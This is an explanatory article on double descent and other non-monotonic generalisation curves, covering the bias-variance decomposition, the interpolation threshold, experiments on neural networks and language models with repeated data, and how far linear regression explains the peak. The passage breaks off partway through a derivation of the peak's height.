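# Non-monotonic generalisation curves and how far linear models explain them

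## What is a non-monotonic generalisation curve, and what would explain one?

A generalisation curve plots a trained model's error on new data against something the experimenter can increase: the size of the model, the number of training examples, or the length of training. The natural guess is that more data always helps, and that size and training time help up to a point and then hurt. Some curves do neither. A curve is non-monotonic if it changes direction along the way, and the best-known puzzling case, double descent, falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. (The U-shaped curve of the textbooks also changes direction, once. The second fall is the surprise.)

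Interest in these curves grew in the late 2010s because neural networks produce them. Linear regression, the old method of predicting a quantity as a weighted sum of measured variables, can show the same peak and second fall, and mathematicians can solve it exactly. Whether the linear case explains the networks depends on the meaning of "linear" and "explains", and people in this dispute use both words in several ways.

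### Why textbooks drew a U

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the model's outputs match a collection of examples, each pairing an input $x$ with a correct output, or label, $y$. Training error is the average mismatch on those examples, and test error is the average mismatch on new examples from the same source. A model overfits when its training error keeps falling while its test error rises, because it has started to fit chance features of the training examples.

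Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, brought the statistician's account of overfitting to neural networks. Suppose one could draw many training sets $D$ of the same size and train a model $f(x;D)$ on each. Write $g(x)$ for the best possible prediction at $x$ (the average of $y$ given $x$) and $\bar f(x)$ for the average prediction over all the training sets. Then the expected squared error at $x$ splits into three parts:

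$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x;D))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g(x))^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(\bar f(x)-g(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f(x;D)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

This decomposition comes from writing the error as $(y-g)+(g-\bar f)+(\bar f-f)$ and squaring it. The cross terms vanish on average, since $y-g$ averages to zero at a given $x$ and $\bar f-f$ averages to zero over training sets. No model can reduce the noise. Bias measures how far the average trained model is from the truth, and variance measures how much the trained model depends on which examples are in the training set. A model that doesn't depend on its data at all has no variance and probably a lot of bias. If a curve passes through every noisy data point, it has almost no bias at those points, but all of their noise becomes variance.

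Geman and colleagues estimated these terms by drawing 100 training sets from an artificial two-class problem, training a small network on each, and comparing the outputs. Each set had 100 points with two input variables. As the number of hidden units (the network's intermediate computing elements) increased from one to 15, bias fell and variance rose. The best size depended on the problem: 15 units did best when the input determined the class, and a single unit did best when the classes overlapped. Training time had a similar effect to size. A four-unit network learning to read handwritten digits with a fifth of their pixels flipped reached its lowest total error after about 100 training steps. Its error then rose, though its fit to the training data kept improving.

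The sum of a falling bias and a rising variance is naturally pictured as a U-shaped curve, with the best balance between the two at the bottom. Practical advice followed from this picture. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard statistics textbook as saying that a model with no errors on its training data has overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly".

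The bias-variance decomposition is an identity that holds for any curve, so a U shape requires the further assumption that variance keeps rising as models grow. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) criticises textbooks for often presenting the decomposition as evidence for the trade-off, and adds that a trade-off in some kinds of model is no reason to expect one in all. If variance rises to a peak and then falls, the same identity yields double descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and calls "trade-off" a misnomer. Wilson fitted polynomials to three regression problems of varying difficulty. At every training set size, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grew with the order of each term did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one. A flexible model that favours simple solutions can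 keep both bias and variance low.

The 1992 experiments couldn't have settled the matter anyway. In the artificial problem, the largest network had 61 weights for 100 data points, so it never had more parameters than data. In the digit problem, each training set held 200 examples with ten target values each, or 2,000 values to fit. Networks with eight or more hidden units had more weights than that, and the largest, with 24 units, had about 6,400. But for the comparison across sizes, Geman and colleagues stopped training each network at the step where its total error was lowest, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a network is trained until it fits its data completely. They noticed a dip in variance among the largest networks and tentatively attributed it to incomplete convergence and early stopping. The 24-unit result rests on only ten training runs, which is too little evidence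 to call the dip an early observation of double descent.

### The interpolation threshold and three ways to cross it

A model interpolates its training data when it fits every example exactly. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model, or a training procedure, can only just do this. In linear regression with $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, fitting the data exactly means solving $n$ equations in $p$ unknowns. There is generally no solution when $p<n$, one when $p=n$, and infinitely many when $p>n$. Past the threshold, where $p>n$, the data alone don't determine which solution to use. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares.

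Counting parameters is a shakier guide for a neural network, since training may fail to find a fit that exists. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore define the threshold by what the procedure achieves. The effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ is the largest number of examples on which it gets training error close to zero:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(T)=\max\big\{\,n:\ \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))\big]\le\varepsilon\,\big\}$$

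where $S$ is a random training set of $n$ examples, $T(S)$ is the model that comes out of training on it, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The threshold lies where this number equals the number of examples actually in use.

There are three ways to cross the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model can barely fit its training data. The first is to hold the data constant and enlarge the model, training each size for as long as is practical. Any double descent that results is called model-wise. The second is to train a single large model and track its test error. Longer training lets the model fit more examples, so its effective complexity grows and the curve may show epoch-wise double descent (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The third, called sample-wise, is to hold the model and training procedure constant and add examples, which crosses the threshold in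 the opposite direction. More data can then make the model worse, because a model that could easily fit a small training set can barely fit a larger one, and can't fit one that is larger still.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that one rule covers all three. When effective complexity is well below or well above the number of examples, increasing it lowers test error, and when the two are close, increasing it may lower or raise test error. They acknowledge that they have no principled way of choosing $\varepsilon$ (they use 0.1) and no formal account of how close the two must be. Since the width of this critical zone can vary with the data and the procedure, the conjecture is more useful for organising observations than for predicting them.

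In a linear model, model size and the amount of data both affect generalisation through the ratio of $n$ to $p$, so a theory of one mostly covers the other. Training time does not appear in that ratio, so a linear explanation of epoch-wise curves needs a separate argument.

### From 1989 to the name "double descent"

The linear peak is about thirty years older than its current name. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to a 1989 paper by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, who trained classifiers on artificial data by minimum-norm linear regression and plotted error against the number of examples. They and the physicists who followed often used the ratio $\alpha=n/p$ as the horizontal axis. In 1990 Opper and colleagues supplied the first theory: for very large models, in particular settings, the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as one moves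 away from $\alpha=1$ in either direction. (Wilson gives the priority to a different 1989 paper, by Opper and co-authors.)

A companion paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, 1989), had already linked the overfitting of minimum-norm classifiers to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix. This spread measures how unevenly the data vary in different directions. The paper proposed two remedies, one linear and one a two-layer network.

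Pattern-recognition researchers then varied the number of features instead. According to Loog and colleagues, Skurichina and Duin showed in 1998 that adding random features to the inputs can improve a classifier at the error peak, and in 2000 Duin published curves of error against the number of features, on real data, that look much like the modern ones.

Belkin and colleagues, in a paper posted in 2018 and published in 2019, named the shape and suggested why earlier researchers might have overlooked it: classical statisticians kept their feature sets small, nonparametric statisticians nearly always smoothed their fits, and people training networks stopped early. Loog and colleagues objected that the effect had not been overlooked, and they are plainly right about the linear case. They also grant that the 2018 paper went well beyond minimum-norm regression, with curves for two-layer networks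 and random forests. The paper's new contribution was the claim that the effect is general. The old results leave open whether all of these curves have one cause.

### Four meanings of "linear"

The claim that linear models explain double descent can be about any of four kinds of model.

| Model | Formula | Linear in the input? | Linear in the trained parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on raw inputs | $w^\top x$ | yes | yes |
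| Fixed-feature model | $w^\top\phi(x)$ | not usually | yes |
| Network linearised around its starting point | $f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$ | no | yes |
| Deep linear network | $W_L\cdots W_2W_1x$ | yes | no |

Regression on raw inputs is the easiest linear model to solve and the least like a neural network. It has one parameter per input variable, so an experimenter can enlarge it only by measuring more variables, which also changes the problem.

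A fixed-feature model avoids this. It first passes the input through fixed functions $\phi$, such as powers of $x$ or random waves, and then does linear regression on the results. Its output can be a highly nonlinear function of the input, but the algebra of least squares still applies because training adjusts only $w$. One can also add any number of features without changing the data. The random-features models in Belkin and colleagues' paper are of this kind, since each is a two-layer network with a random, frozen first layer.

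Linearising a network means replacing it with its first-order approximation around its initial parameters $\theta_0$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ then serves as a fixed set of features, one for each parameter. The approximation is good while the parameters stay close to $\theta_0$, which researchers call the lazy regime. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a very wide network converges without explaining feature learning, the process by which training changes the network's internal representation of its inputs.

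A deep linear network stacks several layers of weights with nothing nonlinear between them. The layers multiply out to a single matrix, so the network can represent only functions that ordinary linear regression can, but it trains differently. The smallest example is $f(x)=abx$, which has two weights to learn. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error, changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $b$, and $b$ at a rate proportional to $a$. If both start near zero, their product barely changes at first and then grows quickly. Regression with a single weight $w$ in place of $ab$ has no such delay.

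Much of the dispute comes from confusing linearity in the inputs with linearity in the parameters. Wilson argues that double descent can be "reproduced and explained with simple linear models", and compares a regression on random features with a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. The claim is about models with fixed features. Wilson says that neural networks differ from other models largely through representation learning, in which the network learns the parameters $v$ of its features $\phi(x,v)$ as well as the weights on those features. The fact that networks are not linear functions of their inputs therefore does not bear on the argument, but evidence that a network's peak depends on how $v$ changes during training would. Deep linear networks help to separate the two kinds of linearity, because they can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression but are nonlinear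 in their parameters. A curve that appears in a deep linear network and never in ordinary regression must come from that nonlinearity.

A linear model doesn't always produce a peak, either. Loog and colleagues note that the linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the gap between two classes, improves steadily in the same studies where minimum-norm regression peaks. Whether a peak appears therefore depends on the loss as well as the form of the model.

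### Three standards of explanation

The least demanding standard for an explanation is that the linear model reproduces the curve's shape. Meeting it proves that double descent, with its peak and second fall, does not require anything specific to neural networks, but it does not show that the same mechanism operates in them, because different causes can produce similar curves. Nakkiran and colleagues point to the linear analogue and write that "similar mechanisms may be at work" in deep networks, but they call a full understanding of those mechanisms an open question.

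A stricter standard is that the linear theory should predict where the peak falls and how high it is, using quantities that can be measured on a real network and its data. Predicting the position alone is weak evidence, because any account that attributes the peak to barely fitting the data, linear or not, will put it at the interpolation threshold. Height is the better test, because it depends on how strongly the model amplifies errors, and rival accounts can differ in their predictions about that. Even so, a formula can predict well without identifying a cause. Zhao makes the same point about scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and data.

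The remaining standard is causal. If some factor produces the peak in the linear theory, then removing that factor from the network should remove the network's peak. A useful intervention changes only that factor. A ridge penalty (which discourages large parameters) or early stopping will flatten most peaks, but both keep the model from fitting its data exactly, so nearly every theory predicts this result and it favours none of them. Label noise, meaning random errors in the training labels, is a good candidate for removal, since one can train on clean labels instead. Nakkiran and colleagues still found peaks in some networks without added label noise. A theory that attributed peaks to such noise alone could not explain these cases, so a linear theory has to include another cause, such as misspecification, where no model in the chosen class can represent the true relation.

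A linear account could meet some of these standards and fail others. It could identify the cause of a peak correctly but get its height wrong, because a network that learns its features may amplify the same errors by a different amount. It could also explain the curve for model size but not for training time, so each needs a separate test.

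## Where have such curves been observed, and where are they absent?

Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues made double descent a topic in deep learning. In the best known of them, they trained ResNet18s of many widths (the number of filters in each layer), up to the standard size, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave each training image a 15% chance of carrying a wrong label, picked at random from the other nine classes. A wrong label stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorise it. They trained each network for 4,000 epochs with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and used none of the usual safeguards against overfitting except random crops and flips of the images. As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak came at about the width where a network could first fit the whole training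 set, including the wrong labels.

### The rest of the 2019 experiments

They repeated the width sweep with a plain five-layer convolutional network (CNN), with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and with the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100. They also repeated it on two translation tasks with Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In most of these settings they also tracked test error during training.

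| Data | Network and optimiser | Added label noise | Peak as size grows? | Peak as training goes on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | none | no (plateau) | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, Adam | none | yes | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | none | yes | no |
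| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN, SGD | none | yes | no |
| Translation | Transformer, Adam | none | yes | no |

On clean CIFAR-10, the ResNet18s' test error plateaus near the interpolation threshold and then falls again. With added label noise, the plateau becomes a peak. The ResNet18s and CNNs trained on CIFAR-100 peak even without added label noise, as do the translation models. The optimiser also matters, since the CNN on clean CIFAR-10 peaked under Adam but not under SGD.

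The curves over training time depend much more on noise. Nakkiran and colleagues found epoch-wise double descent in every noisy setting where they looked for it, but in none of the eight clean ones. With 20% noise on CIFAR-10, the shape also depended on the size of the ResNet18. Small networks, which never came close to fitting the data, kept improving with training. For medium-sized networks, which only just reached zero training error by the end, test error followed a U-shaped curve, so stopping early was best. Test error fell a second time only for large networks, and in some runs with 10% noise it ended lower than its first minimum. Double descent appeared with different optimisers (Adam, SGD, and SGD with momentum) and learning-rate schedules.

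The clearest case of extra data doing harm comes from the translation models. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers of various sizes on 4,000 and on 18,000 examples from a German-to-English dataset of TED talks. The larger training set usually gave the better model. But fitting 18,000 examples takes a bigger model than fitting 4,000, so the peak for the larger set occurred at a larger model size, and at some intermediate sizes the model trained on 4.5 times as much data did worse. The effect was milder for CNNs on CIFAR-10, where quadrupling the data made no difference over a range of model sizes.

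In all these experiments, anything that made the training set harder to fit, such as more label noise, more examples or data augmentation (the crops and flips), also moved the peak towards larger models. A fixed-feature model with random waves as features and pictures of clothing as data behaved in the same way. Its test error peaked where the number of features equalled the number of examples.

### What the 2019 hypothesis leaves open

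Effective model complexity is the number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. It improves on older measures such as the VC dimension, which describe what a class of models could fit in principle. Those measures do not depend on training time or label noise, both of which move the peak.

The hypothesis that Nakkiran and colleagues built on it does not specify the tolerance for "almost perfectly" or the width of the critical region around the threshold. It also covers only "natural" data distributions and does not define "natural".

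The hypothesis is hard to refute because it is compatible with a peak, a plateau or a steady fall in test error inside the critical region. Clean CIFAR-10 is therefore not a counterexample. Rising test error far from the threshold would count against the hypothesis, and some of the later evidence comes close to showing this.

### Label noise as an experimental condition

Adding label noise strengthens every version of double descent, but as model size grows, the peak also appears without added noise, both on CIFAR-100 and in translation. OpenAI, where Nakkiran did part of the work as an intern, describes the peak without added noise as "smaller and easy to miss". There is stronger evidence that double descent over training time depends on label noise. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which epoch-wise double descent appears with noisy labels and disappears when the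 noise is removed. This agrees with the eight cases from 2019 in which it did not appear without added noise.

Noise on this scale does occur in practice. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of 300 million images. That figure measures only how many labels are wrong, and human errors differ in kind from the experimental noise. People who mislabel a photograph of a wolf tend to call it a dog, whereas the experimental noise is as likely to change the label to "lorry". Ordinary public datasets also contain labelling errors, so experiments with no added noise still include some.

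Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a convenient way to increase misspecification, and don't think the randomness itself matters. They describe a thought experiment, which they didn't run, where labels are corrupted by a fixed rule so intricate that its output is effectively random for the networks being trained. A perfect classifier could undo the rule, so the data would technically contain no noise, but they expect exactly the same double descent.

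Some researchers who have repeated these experiments do not accept the standard picture. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, Gu (2024) set up a replication with three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on 4,000 handwritten digits, and noted two dissents. Chaudhary and colleagues proposed in 2023 that double descent may not be an inherent feature of deep learning. Xue and colleagues argued in 2022 that with a lot of label noise, the largest models get worse again, which they called a "final ascent".

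### Classical learners

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) surveyed older methods much more broadly in *LCDB 1.1*, recording how the error of 28 standard classifiers changes with the number of training examples on 265 datasets, most of them tables of measurements. Each curve averages 25 repeats, and successive training sets differ in size by only about 9%, so a narrow peak is hard to miss. They counted a curve as ill-behaved only if its departure from the expected shape was statistically significant after correcting for the many pairs of points compared.

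On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, with the features left unscaled, 11.1% of the curves got significantly worse somewhere as data were added. Only 4.4% had a peak with a recovery after it. Another pattern, which they call dipping, was more common at 7.1%: error rises and has not recovered by the end of the curve. (They note that longer curves might change the picture, especially for dipping, so some dips could be unfinished peaks.)

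The 4.4% rate of peaks is below the 5% false-alarm rate that the test could produce in the worst case, but the peaks aren't spread evenly across methods. Linear discriminant analysis, a linear classifier closely related to least squares, peaks where the number of examples roughly equals the number of features, as expected from the studies of the 1990s. Irregularities of any kind appear in 37.7% of its curves, compared with 17.0% for a classifier based on ridge regression, 5.3% for logistic regression and 3.0% for random forests. So sample-wise peaks do occur in practice, but they are rare, and a few methods account for most of them.

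Yan and colleagues ran every method at its default settings and leave open whether tuning would remove the irregularities. Rescaling the features made little difference for most methods, although one form of it made the ridge classifier's curves almost entirely well behaved. Their small neural network is weak evidence either for or against such curves. Its curves were irregular in 27.9% of cases, but standardising the features removed most of the irregularities, and several of the peaks came from an accidental interaction between the batch size and the number of examples.

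### Autoencoders and diffusion models

All the models so far learn to predict a supplied label or translation. An autoencoder instead learns to compress and reconstruct its input, and reports conflict on whether it shows double descent. *Does Double Descent Occur in Self-Supervised Learning?* (2023) found no double descent in either an ordinary or a linear autoencoder. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) also found none in linear autoencoders, but reports double and triple descent in nonlinear ones.

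If the later result holds, the nonlinear autoencoder has a peak on a task where the linear autoencoder has none. This appears to count against a linear explanation, but the experiments don't test a fixed-feature model. The linear autoencoder is a deep linear network, because it multiplies its input by two trained matrices in turn.

Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise, give a stranger curve. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained networks on 512 to 8,192 small greyscale photographs of faces. Ordinary training adds fresh noise to a photograph each time it is used. They instead made a fixed number $m$ of noisy copies of each of the $n$ photographs, so that the model had a finite set of targets to fit. The networks had between 29,000 and 240 million parameters, and each trained for two million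 steps.

As the number of parameters grew, test loss fell, rose to a peak where training loss reached zero, and fell again. The peak lay roughly where the number of parameters equals $nmd$, which is about 17 million for $n = 2{,}048$ photographs of $d = 1{,}024$ pixels with $m = 8$ noisy copies each. This is the familiar pattern, except that the second fall stopped well above the first minimum, so the best unregularised model was a small one.

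Urfin and colleagues also solved a random-features version of the problem. With a single noisy copy per example, it behaves like standard regression, and test loss falls below its first minimum on the second descent. With two copies, the advantage of very large models is already shrinking. Test loss starts rising at around $n$ features regardless of the number of copies but peaks at $nm$, so with many copies the rise starts far below the interpolation threshold. The 2019 hypothesis would not predict this, but it assumes independent examples, and noisy copies of the same face aren't independent.

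Real diffusion models train on each image about 2,000 times. If the rule $nmd$ carried over to CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 colour images, the peak would lie at around 300 billion parameters. Urfin and colleagues don't expect the rule to hold in general, so this figure only indicates the scale, but it suggests that anyone enlarging a diffusion model in practice will see the rise and never reach the peak. Urfin and colleagues used a single dataset and models much smaller than the best current ones.

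When they stopped training each network at its lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and larger networks always did better on that measure. But image quality, scored by comparing the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, still had a double descent. They conjecture that stopping at the best image quality would remove this too, but no one has tested it.

### Language models that see the same text again

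A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers have mostly trained these models on each piece of text only once, so experiments that repeat the training text are the natural place to look for double descent. These experiments come in two designs.

A non-monotonic curve appears when only part of the training text repeats. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained Transformers on 100 billion tokens each. They drew 90% of the tokens from text used once and 10% from a small subset, repeated as needed to fill its share. Repeating a large subset a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny one very many times, but the damage was severe in between. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform nearly as badly as one with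 340 million. The damage was greatest where the model's loss on the repeated text was approaching zero.

Hernandez and colleagues also saw full epoch-wise double descent, but only under extreme conditions. When repeats made up 90% of the training tokens, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, the bump became a long plateau. They had added no noise to the text, but language may be inherently noisy, because the same words can have many continuations and a training text contains only one of them.

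Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the design with modern training budgets of around 20 tokens per parameter, again with a tenth of the tokens coming from repeats. At six model sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters, loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. The worst number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest. Loss falls so slowly with extra computation that the largest model, at its worst point, did only as well as a run without repeats would have done with 67% of the computation. (That estimate relies on a curve fitted to six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the peak itself as the firmer finding.) They obtain a similar peak from a misspecified linear regression with duplicated examples,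 which meets the least demanding standard of explanation by reproducing the shape of the curve.

The horizontal axis in these experiments is the number of repeats at a fixed length of training. This is different from model size and training time, and not quite the same as the amount of data, so the hump is related to double descent but is not an instance of it.

The other design repeats the whole training set. Here almost everyone finds a U:

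- Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, used between 10 million and 100 million tokens of web text, and validation loss (test error measured on held-out text) was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs.
- Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, held the text constant and varied the model. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.
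- *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) followed one model for 100 epochs. Its loss reached a minimum at epoch 16 and rose for the whole of the remaining run.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) is the one report of a second fall. In several models trained on 100 million tokens, the loss rose at 200 epochs and then fell again. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out when they fitted their scaling law, because the law assumes that loss never rises with more epochs. A run of 100 epochs would have ended before the rise. The recent U-shaped curves may therefore come from double descents cut off before the second fall, or they may really be U-shaped, and the experiments don't distinguish the two.

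Diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right, have been trained for longer. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports runs of up to 1,000 epochs. These models also eventually overfit, sooner if they were larger and later if they had more distinct text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers 24,000 runs and comes closest to a comprehensive survey. For a fixed amount of text, the curve of final loss against model size was usually U-shaped, and a minority of runs had a double descent.

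Size has a similar effect in ordinary language models when data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes on 200 million tokens, choosing the best number of epochs for each. The model with 1.4 billion parameters still did worse than the one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every training step and so acts much like a ridge penalty. With weight decay of up to about 30 times the usual amount, every increase in size from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters helped.

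### Does the peak matter in practice?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) class double descent as an edge case that surprises researchers but rarely affects people who build models for practical use. They argue that suitable regularisation removes it, and that practitioners nearly always regularise, either explicitly or through early stopping and SGD itself. They suggest this may be why the peak is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale. They still consider double descent useful for testing broad theories of deep learning, but see little value in studying it as a puzzle in its own right.

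The best supported way to remove the peaks is early stopping. When Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each run at its best point, most of their peaks disappeared, and they never found a case in which more data hurt. However, ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 without added label noise still showed double descent as model size increased. This exception is awkward because both the network and the dataset are standard.

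SGD is a weaker candidate. The 2019 CNNs peaked under SGD on both noisy CIFAR-10 and clean CIFAR-100, so whatever regularisation SGD provides isn't enough by itself. Mild explicit regularisation isn't always enough either. CNNs with ordinary weight decay still had peaks over both size and training time, and the translation models peaked despite label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. Kim and colleagues found that the usual weight decay was far too weak when data were scarce. A well-tuned penalty removes the peak, as the theory of linear regression also predicts, but a default setting may not, and a practitioner who doesn't know about the peak has less reason to tune.

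The scaling studies are a different matter, because regularisation may have little to do with why they show no peak.

### What a single pass implies

Suppose a model goes through its training data once and the examples are independent. Write $\theta_t$ for its parameters after $t$ examples, $z_{t+1}$ for the next example and $\ell$ for the loss. The model has not met $z_{t+1}$ before, so its expected loss on that example is simply its test loss:

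$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_t;z_{t+1})\,\big|\,\theta_t\big]=L_{\text{test}}(\theta_t)$$

When a model sees each training example only once, the training loss recorded along the way is an unbiased estimate of test loss, so the two can't diverge as they do when a model trains repeatedly on the same data. Test loss could still rise for other reasons, such as a learning rate that is too high, but not through the usual cause of an epoch-wise peak, which is training on the same examples until the model fits them.

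The peak over model size is missing for a related reason. Chinchilla scaling, a widely used rule for dividing computation between model size and data, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, and developers who want models that are cheap to run use as many as 2,000. Parameter counts are only a crude guide to a neural network's interpolation threshold, but these models are very unlikely to be anywhere near fitting all their text. Since the rule increases size and data together, a series of ever larger models never crosses the threshold. A linear regression with 20 examples per parameter, enlarged in the same way, wouldn't show a peak either. Smooth scaling curves are therefore not evidence against double descent in large networks, nor evidence for or against the linear account of it.

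A single pass over web text can still repeat parts of it unintentionally, because some near-duplicates remain even after aggressive filtering, as Chudnovsky and colleagues point out. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their results to models with hundreds of billions of parameters and predicted noticeable damage from as few as two repeats. They added that the damage would probably be milder in practice, because such models train on far more than 100 billion tokens.

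Fresh text is also running short. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. In the random-features theory of Yang and colleagues, repeated data behave almost like fresh data as long as the model is small compared with the dataset. Once the model size that single-pass scaling recommends is comparable to the number of training examples, the model can overfit, and the best result depends on when training stops.

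## Why does linear regression peak when parameters equal data points?

Take a linear model with two inputs and two weights, and suppose the true weights are (1, 1), so that the correct output is the sum of the inputs. There are two training examples. The input (−1, 3) ought to have the label 2, but noise has made it 3. The input (0, 1) ought to have the label 1, but noise has made it 0. To fit both exactly, the weights must satisfy

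$$-w_1+3w_2=3,\qquad w_2=0,$$

and the only solution is (−3, 0). Each label was wrong by one, yet the first weight is wrong by four and has the wrong sign. Rohin Shah gave this example in the Alignment Newsletter.

With the correct labels, the same two equations give (1, 1), so the noise causes the error. With the noisy labels, the squared distance between the estimated and true weights is 17, but noise of this size need not cause so large an error. If we leave out the second example, the minimum-norm solution is (−0.3, 0.9), and the squared distance is only 1.7. If we instead add a third example, say the input (2, 1) with its correct label 3, no weights fit all three exactly. Least squares then gives about (0.83, 1.17), and the squared distance drops to 0.06, though a less convenient third example would help less. These three cases show the interpolation peak on a small scale, since the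 error is largest when there are as many examples as weights.

### Dividing by small numbers

In general, let $X$ be a matrix whose $n$ rows are the training inputs and whose $d$ columns are the input variables. The model has one weight per variable, so $d$ is also the number of parameters (called $p$ above). The labels are $y=X\beta+e$, where $\beta$ holds the best possible weights and $e$ holds the errors those weights still make on the training examples.

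The singular value decomposition, which exists for every matrix, splits $X$ into separate directions:

$$X=\sum_r s_r\,u_r v_r^\top$$

The $v_r$ are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, and the $u_r$ are perpendicular patterns across the $n$ examples. The singular value $s_r$ is positive and measures how far the training inputs spread out along $v_r$. Least squares undoes the multiplication by $X$, so it has to divide by each $s_r$. For a new input $x$, the fitted weights $\hat\beta$ then give a prediction that differs from the best linear one by

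$$x^\top\hat\beta-x^\top\beta=\sum_r\frac{1}{s_r}\,(x^\top v_r)(u_r^\top e)\;-\;x^\top(I-P)\beta$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions in which the training inputs vary. The last term is zero unless $d>n$. It is there because the minimum-norm solution puts zero weight on any direction that the training inputs don't cover, and so loses that part of $\beta$.

The peak occurs because, when the training inputs hardly vary along some direction, fitting even a small discrepancy in the labels requires a very steep slope in that direction. In the two-point example, the singular values are 3.30 and 0.30. The noise has a component of 1.25 in the pattern that belongs to the smaller value, and dividing by 0.30 gives an error of 4.12 in the weights. The square of that error is 16.96, nearly all of the total squared error of 17.

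Small singular values are typical when $n$ is close to $d$. Suppose the input variables are independent with variance one, so an input has a squared length of about $d$. After $n$ examples, on average only $d-n$ of a new input's squared length lies outside the directions already covered. The $d$th example therefore adds a new direction, but only about 1 of its squared length of about $d$ lies along it. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works through an idealised case in which the first $d-1$ inputs are perpendicular and all have length $d$. Adding one random input reduces the smallest singular value from $d$ to about 0.7 or less.

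Far from the threshold, the smallest non-zero singular value is well above zero. By the Bai–Yin law, a standard result on large random matrices, it is roughly $|\sqrt n-\sqrt d|$ for $n$ examples and $d$ variables. With 100 examples, that is 2.9 for 50 variables, 0.5 for 90 and 4.1 for 200. The formula is symmetric in $n$ and $d$ because transposing a matrix doesn't change its singular values, which is why the error falls on both sides of the peak.

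### How high the peak is

The peak's height depends on how the inputs are distributed. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, solved the case of independent Gaussian inputs with variance one and Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Breiman and Freedman had solved it for $d\le n$ in 1983. For such inputs, the excess error (test error minus the unavoidable $\sigma^2$) is the squared distance $\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$.

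The calculation is short. When $d<n$, averaging over the noise leaves

$$\sigma^2\sum_r \frac{1}{s_r^2}=\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(X^\top X)^{-1}\big]$$

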